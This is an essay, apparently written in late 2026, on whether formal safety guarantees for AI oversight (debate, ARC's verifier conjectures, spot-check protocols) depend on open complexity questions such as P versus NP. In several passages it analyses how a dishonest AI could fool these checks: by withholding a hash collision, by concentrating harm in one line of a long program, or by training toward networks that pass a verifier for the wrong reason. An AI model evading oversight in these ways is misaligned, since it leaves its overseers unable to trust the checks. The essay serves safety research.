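Less stable arguments also make training harder. With d levels of sub-claims, the theorem guarantees an honest A an expected payoff of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), and training needs on the order of ρ^d debates to get a useful signal. With five levels, that is about 1,000 debates if ρ = 4 and 100,000 if ρ = 10.

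A dishonest A gains nothing from instability, because the theorem that B can limit A's payoff for false answers does not assume stability, or that any problem is hard. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) outline how a company might argue that an AI research agent trained by debate will not sabotage its work. For this reason, they treat stability as a condition for usefulness more than for safety, and they expect the protocol to return no answer to questions with unstable arguments. They list stability among the claims the safety argument needs, but leave the evidence blank because they do not yet know how to support it.

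AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory*, a list of open problems from the UK AI Security Institute, expects most real computations to contain at least one unstable step. For example, an AI might first restate the question, and a mistake there could spoil everything that follows. This remark refers to the earlier definition; under the corrected one, a conclusion that depends on a single sub-claim has ρ = 1, and the difficulty comes from arguments with many essential steps. AISI also asks how to test whether pieces of evidence are independent, since an AI could present many that look separate but come from the same source.

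### Which assumptions fail silently

| Assumption | How people could discover that it is false | Result if nobody notices |
|---|---|---|
| No efficient prover can break the hash function (Chen and colleagues) | Someone publishes two inputs with the same hash | The verifier may accept false answers |
| One-way functions and obfuscation exist (Christiano and colleagues) | Someone finds a general way to invert functions or see through obfuscation | Researchers may give up on a defence that is possible |
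| Arguments are stable (Brown-Cohen and colleagues) | Honest debaters do badly on questions with known answers | The protocol rejects correct answers |
| Training has produced a strong enough B (Buhl and colleagues) | Further training of B against a fixed A lowers A's payoff | A may be rewarded for false answers |
| Human judges have no large systematic errors (Buhl and colleagues) | Judgements disagree with the facts where people can check them | Training rewards answers that exploit the errors |

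The cryptographic assumptions are the easiest to refute publicly, because anyone can check a published collision. But this requires the person or system that finds a collision to publish it. Anthropic and OpenAI are keeping their methods secret for security reasons, and a dishonest AI would have its own reason not to publish. In the spot-check protocol, a forged proof passes the same tests as a genuine one, so the verifier would not detect it.

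A lack of stability is easier to notice. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that A's average payoff shows whether training has succeeded, since it falls below a known threshold if A cannot find stable arguments that it understands. This test works only if B is strong, because a weak B would let A earn a high payoff with false answers. The theorem shows that a good enough B exists, but the procedure that constructs it requires the true answers and cannot be run in practice, so developers would have to rely on ordinary training to find B. Buhl and colleagues consider it a major gap in their argument that nothing guarantees the debaters explore their best strategies.

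Systematic human error is the hardest to detect. In mathematics, developers can compare human judgements with known answers, but the results may not carry over to questions that nobody can check. For those questions, Buhl and colleagues suggest looking for known biases, though this would miss any bias that people have not yet recognized.

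## Whether the implication counts against the method, the proof or the formalization

A conditional guarantee has the form "if S, then G", where S is an open statement and G is the guarantee. If the implication runs the other way, so that proving G would also prove S, the researcher who proposed G has to decide what to give up: the method, the hope of proving that it works, or the particular statement chosen to represent safety.

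### What the implication does to the probability of G

If G implies S, then S is true whenever G is, so G can't be more probable than S. Suppose a researcher gives G a 60% chance, treats it as unrelated to S, and then discovers the implication. This rules out the case where G is true and S is false, so the researcher has to move that case's probability to the remaining cases.

If S initially had a 98% probability, the impossible combination had a 1.2% probability, and ruling it out lowers the probability of G from 60% to 59.5%. If S initially had a 5% probability, the impossible combination had a 57% probability, and ruling it out lowers G to 7%. S becomes more probable in both cases, rising from 5% to nearly 12% in the second, because any evidence for G is now also evidence for S.

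The bound only limits G from above. A specific method can fail even if S is certain.

### What theorists believe

William Gasarch, a complexity theorist at the University of Maryland, has polled his colleagues three times. The third poll appeared in 2019 in Hemaspaandra's *SIGACT News Complexity Theory Column 100*. For some questions, Gasarch also reported the answers of respondents who had thought seriously about P versus NP, whom he called "experts".

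| Statement | All respondents who agreed | Experts who agreed |
|---|---|---|
| P ≠ NP | 88% of 124 | 99% |
| P = BPP | 65% of 94 | 98% |
| The polynomial hierarchy does not collapse | 85% of 103 | Not reported |
| 3-SAT has no polynomial-size circuits | 91% of 99 | Not reported |

The polynomial hierarchy is a series of classes that begins with NP and coNP and continues with classes defined by longer chains of "for some" and "for every". If NP = coNP, the hierarchy collapses to NP. Anyone who thinks it doesn't collapse must therefore accept that NP ≠ coNP, which the poll did not cover directly.

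These figures are shares of respondents, not probabilities. Everyone who explained a "no" on the hierarchy also expressed a lack of confidence. The majority of theorists has been wrong before. *SIGACT News Complexity Theory Column 74*, which introduced the second poll, lists beliefs that most theorists held earlier in the editor's career. They believed that interactive proofs could not reach PSPACE and that NL ≠ coNL, which is the analogue of NP ≠ coNP for machines with logarithmic memory. Both beliefs turned out to be false. Most theorists also believed that P ≠ BPP, but the majority now believes that P = BPP.

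The majority has sometimes been right, and *Guess Which Way?* (2024) gives the four-colour theorem as an example. But it was wrong twice more in 2026. Many of Aaronson's colleagues had been extremely confident that the exponent of matrix multiplication was 2, and OpenAI proved that it is 9/4. The Exponential Time Hypothesis was also refuted, which led Aaronson to lower his confidence in P ≠ NP from 97% to 95%. The proofs of VP ≠ VNP then brought it back up to 96%.

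The evidence for P = BPP has improved since the poll. Gasarch wondered why a third of the respondents rejected it, when all 13 people who answered the question in 2012 had accepted it. He guessed that one reason was slower progress. L = RL, the corresponding statement for logarithmic memory, seemed harder to prove than it had ten years earlier, and he added, "Maybe it's not true!" OpenAI's proof of L = RL in October 2026 removes that reason for doubt.

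### When theorists believe the statement

If the deterministic method is guaranteed to estimate, to within 0.1, how often any network outputs 1, then P = BPP. Nearly all experts accept P = BPP, so this implication barely lowers the probability that the guarantee is true. Their main reason for accepting P = BPP also supports the guarantee, because a deterministic method of this kind exists if some problem in E needs exponential-size circuits.

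That is a claim about existence, though. In a comment on the poll, Donald Knuth stressed the difference between an algorithm existing and someone knowing it. Mathematicians know that every family of graphs closed under certain simplifications has a polynomial-time algorithm that recognizes its members, but they can name the algorithm for only a few families. A developer needs a particular method, and P = BPP does not show that any particular method works.

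The implication mainly counts against the prospect of a proof. Another of Gasarch's questions separates belief in a statement from belief that a proof is near. He asked people who thought P ≠ NP to imagine respected theorists telling them that someone had resolved the problem, but not which way. Of 89 people, 72 still chose P ≠ NP and 17 switched to P = NP. Gasarch would have switched too, because a proof of P = NP might need only one clever algorithm, whereas he saw no progress towards a proof of P ≠ NP.

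By the same reasoning, if someone announces a three-page proof of a guarantee that implies P = BPP, the proof probably contains a mistake, even though the guarantee may well be true.

Sometimes nobody needs the proof that would settle an open question, as with the lower bounds on debate that Brown-Cohen and colleagues studied.

### When theorists doubt the statement

If some verifier accepted every reversible circuit with property P, given suitable advice, and never accepted any other circuit, then NP would equal coNP. At least 85% of Gasarch's respondents are committed to rejecting that equality, and so are ARC's researchers. In this case, the implication counts against the method. Probably not every safe network has a short, checkable and infallible explanation, and better proof techniques would not help.

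Many researchers expected NL and coNL to differ before they were proved equal, which is a reason not to treat the promise as refuted. The promise is still a poor basis for a safety plan, and it is more sensible to ask for a weaker guarantee.

### Looking for a weaker statement that is still enough

The formalization is at fault if some weaker statement would serve the safety purpose just as well without implying S. It is hard to show that the weaker statement does not imply S. Usually one can only report that nobody knows how to derive S from it, and someone may find a way later. The matter is clear only when someone proves the weaker statement, since it then cannot imply anything we are still unable to prove.

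The first condition depends on which cases the weaker statement leaves out and how they arise. A failure rate of one in a million may be tolerable if failures occur at random, but it may offer no protection if an attacker or a training process selects for them.

ARC's conjecture lets the verifier wrongly accept up to 1% of random circuits. If a developer used such a verifier to decide whether a network is safe to release, an attacker who can find advice strings could draw random circuits until the verifier accepts one. This takes about 100 attempts if the verifier accepts 1% of them. For large n, the accepted circuit would almost certainly have an input that violates P, because hardly any random circuits have the property.

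An even easier attack is to pick one of the rare circuits that leave a third of their bits unchanged, since the verifier may accept all of them although most violate P. The conjecture limits errors only for circuits drawn at random, and training is also a selection process. If developers reward networks for passing the verifier, training may find ones that pass for the wrong reason.

The 99% version is not enough to certify a network, and for certification the difficulty belongs to the problem itself. But the Alignment Research Center describes its real interest as the informal claim that surprising behaviour always comes from structure that someone can point out. The 99% version may be enough for that purpose. The 100% version demanded more than the informal claim required, so the fault there was in the formalization.

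A deterministic estimator that is accurate for every context without being given an explanation would imply P = BPP. ARC's matching sampling principle instead averages the error over contexts. Suppose each context is a user's message, and a model behaves catastrophically on one message in a million. If the estimate is wrong for exactly those messages, the average error is tiny. But at ten million messages a day, there would still be about ten catastrophes a day, and an attacker who tried a million random messages would have a 63% chance of causing at least one.

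The average also depends on where the messages come from. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Geoffrey Irving recalled that Google DeepMind had trained a model called Sparrow to answer factual questions without saying anything racist. When the developers trained it on poetry as well, its factual answers remained acceptable, but it readily wrote racist poems. An average over factual questions would not have revealed this.

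The matching sampling principle covers every possible setting of the weights, so it still applies if training produces an unusual one, as long as someone can find the explanation. The theorems on wide random networks average over the weights, so they might not apply to the particular weights that training produces.

One could instead allow bad contexts to exist as long as no attacker with limited computing time can find one. But if a program can quickly recognize a bad context, finding one is an NP search problem. A proof that bad contexts always exist but no efficient attacker can find them would therefore prove P ≠ NP, which is another open statement.

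A theorem about most inputs can be true when the same claim about every input is false, so neither is a safe approximation to the other. For some specially structured inputs, quantum algorithms need far fewer queries than ordinary ones. But Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, reports an AI proof that a quantum algorithm answering a yes-or-no question about a huge string of random bits has no superpolynomial advantage on most strings.

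Barbara and colleagues disproved the original claim by showing that no single-prover protocol saves much work for every computation and every oracle. Chen and colleagues proved a version restricted to robust computations, whose output stays correct when a small fraction of the oracle's answers are wrong.

Their definition already allows for malice in where the prover puts its wrong answers, because the output must survive them wherever they fall, but not for malice in the choice of task. An AI that writes a long program, for example, can put the harm in a single line, where random checks would probably miss it. Training that rewards the prover for passing would favour tasks in which a few false answers change the result.

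Safety therefore still holds after this change only if harm must be widespread to matter, and the developer has to know that before relying on the result.

### Why failure with an oracle can matter more for oversight

In complexity theory, an oracle only tests a proof technique, and theorists welcome techniques that fail to relativize. A theorem such as IP = PSPACE is true even though it fails with some oracles. In oversight, however, the oracle can represent a person who will take part in the protocol. If a theorem fails when everyone has access to that person's judgement, it does not apply to the system that the developer plans to build. The version without an oracle is still true, but only of a system whose judge is a known formula.

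This argument does not extend to every oracle in alignment research, because it depends on the real system containing something that nobody can inspect. When a developer estimates how often a network misbehaves, the weights are available, so an oracle result shows only that a method must use them. Such a result limits the proof, as it does in complexity theory.

People are not arbitrary oracles, and certainly not the random ones used in the counterexamples to single-prover protocols. A protocol that works for every oracle also works for a consistent human judge, but one that fails for some oracle may still work for people.

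But structure helps only if the protocol can use it. Nobody can evaluate human judgement at a point such as (7, 20), however orderly that judgement is. A designer who relies on a regularity in human judgement therefore has to state it as a condition of the theorem, as Chen and colleagues did with robustness, so that others can test whether people satisfy it.

Regularities in a person's judgment also help attackers. An AI trained to win a person's approval may learn which kinds of question that person always gets wrong, whereas a random oracle has no biases to exploit.

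### Where the researchers disagree

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) treats its formal conjectures as tests of an informal belief. If someone found a trivial verifier, ARC would only revise the conjecture's statement. After an informative refutation, it might lose faith that neural networks are explainable in its sense and change research direction. ARC thinks the conjecture is more likely to be true for an uninteresting reason than false for an uninteresting reason. It does not count the lack of a proof against the method, because it suspects that no proof exists.

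One difficulty for ARC's belief is unrelated to complexity classes. A language model tends to follow "Barack" with "Obama" because of political history rather than the structure of the network. Any formalization has to accept some facts without explanation. If it accepts too many, "the model behaves well whenever we ask it to" could be one of them, and a deceptive model would pass.

Irving, who worked on debate at the UK AI Security Institute and has since co-founded the research organization Resolution, expects less from proofs. He told 80,000 Hours that theory is one of several ways to learn about superintelligent systems before they exist, alongside training the strongest models available and designing small experiments. Theorists write down a mathematical model of such a system and look for obstacles. He would like to be able to prove to AI companies that one oversight algorithm fails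 at a given obstacle and that another does not.

According to Irving, nobody can yet prove, even in a toy setting, that oversight works for a model with a collection of superhuman heuristics. The theorems on debate do not contradict this, because they add conditions such as stable arguments or an honest debater that can check every step. Irving also points out that people found the obfuscated arguments problem in experiments with human debaters before describing it mathematically. On this view, learning that a proof would settle an open question is useful mainly if it leads researchers to an obstacle that real systems will meet.

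Aaronson's doubt is about the formalization, which comes before any proof. In his October 2025 talk on theory and alignment, he observed that theorems such as IP = PSPACE apply only when the verifier has a mathematical statement to check. He asked how anyone would formalize the claim that an AI will be nice and do what he wants, and suggested that this might be 90% of the problem. He still hoped that complexity theory could contribute something.

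Critics of provable safety extend this doubt to the physical world. Andrew Dickson argued in 2024 that strong guarantees about AI systems acting there are out of reach, because physics, chemistry and biology lack complete sets of symbolic rules for a prover to use, and nobody could collect accurate enough data about the starting conditions. A researcher can avoid this objection by making a claim only about a program's outputs, such as that a detector never labels any of them catastrophic. The guarantee then depends on the detector, and no result about P = BPP or NP = coNP would show whether the detector is right.

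### What is still open in December 2026

On 3 December 2026, Fortnow wrote in Computational Complexity that P versus NP had become the biggest open problem in mathematics, now that AI had helped prove the Riemann hypothesis. Several other statements must also be open, because proving any of them would prove P ≠ NP. They include NP ≠ coNP, P ≠ BPP, the existence of one-way functions and the negation of ARC's no-coincidence conjecture.

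This argument does not cover P = BPP, NP = coNP or the claim that some problem in NEXP lacks polynomial-size circuits, but nobody has proved those either. The proofs of VP ≠ VNP do not help much, because algebraic circuits may be much weaker than ordinary ones, as Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity.

### Whether "it would settle an open question" still means "nobody will prove it"

In 2026, AI systems greatly weakened the usual inference that nobody will soon prove something able people have failed to prove for fifty years.

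In November, OpenAI proved that the exponent of matrix multiplication is above 2, which Aaronson had never expected to be much easier than proving P ≠ NP. The same evening, it released a proof that a Fourier transform of N numbers needs about N√(log N) linear gates, with matching upper and lower bounds. A few days earlier, Yupan Liu had used AI to prove QIP(2) = PSPACE, meaning that a quantum interactive proof with two messages is as powerful as one with polynomially many. Aaronson wrote that Liu's result would have been one of the top results of 2025, and that he now had to remind himself it had happened.

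Expert forecasts did badly. In January 2026 Gasarch thought that the Unique Games Conjecture, a claim about how hard it is to find approximate solutions, would take another 10 to 20 years. It took about seven months, as he recounts in Computational Complexity. In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Fortnow admits that in 2022 he failed to imagine that AI would be finding proofs within five years. Some respondents to the 2019 poll came closer. Ryan Krusinga expected AI progress to resolve P versus NP sooner than people thought, and Bogdan Grechuk predicted that within 20 years mathematicians would press a button and wait for the proof.

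Laplace's rule of succession shows how much the amount of effort matters. After fifty years of failure, it gives a 1 in 52 chance, about 2%, of success in the next year. If AI systems did another fifty years' worth of work in that year, it would give about 50%. A reader named Patrick made a similar point in reply to Fortnow, arguing that AI may soon do the equivalent of centuries of research in months or even days.

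The calculation assumes that each year of work is equally likely to succeed, and Fortnow rejects that assumption for P versus NP. A proof of P ≠ NP would have to show, among other things, that no setting of a neural network's weights solves the clique problem efficiently, and nobody really understands why neural networks are as powerful as they are. He compares using language models on the problem without a good approach to having many cavemen work together to reach the moon. He believes a proof needs new techniques that AI won't find on its own.

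AI has already changed the approach to at least one old problem. *Conjectures that I thought would not be proved in my lifetime....were* (Gasarch, 2026) describes a result on how many colours are needed to colour the plane so that no two points at distance 1 match. Aubrey de Grey showed in 2018 that at least five are needed, using a network of 1,581 points. OpenAI raised the number to six by showing that any colouring with five colours would give another of a more regular kind, and that no colouring of that kind exists. Gasarch had assumed that OpenAI had found a larger network. Regular colourings were an existing idea used in a new way. One example doesn't show that AI can do the same for P versus NP, where Aaronson and Fortnow now disagree about whether a proof is near.

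A long record of human failure has therefore become weak evidence that a proof is out of reach. A researcher who abandoned a guarantee in September 2026 because it implied L = RL would have done so a few weeks before OpenAI proved L = RL. Barriers are theorems, so they still hold. No relativizing argument can prove P = BPP, whether a human or an AI produces it, so a researcher can still use the barriers to reject a proposed proof or decide which techniques to try.

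AI systems are also settling questions in the direction experts did not expect, and refuting S would also refute G. Before 2026, a researcher could assume that a widely believed S posed no risk to G. After the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, it makes sense to assign a probability of a few percent that S will be refuted.

If an AI proved a strong alignment guarantee, people might not be able to follow the proof. *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设* (许, 2026) reports that OpenAI asked Ryan Williams to lead the work of understanding, checking and releasing an AI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. He recruited Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, who had proposed the hypothesis. Impagliazzo called the first version completely unreadable, so the group prepared a clearer one before the release, and there are plans for a proof that people can read in full.

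A developer could rely on a guarantee without reading its proof, since a program such as Lean can check every step. But Gasarch notes that someone still has to check that the theorem in the code is the intended one. Szeider did this for the refutation and found that the Lean version states the intended result correctly, although with a weaker bound that is still subexponential. He could compare the Lean statement with a hypothesis that researchers had stated precisely in 1999, but there is no agreed statement to use for a guarantee that an AI system is safe.
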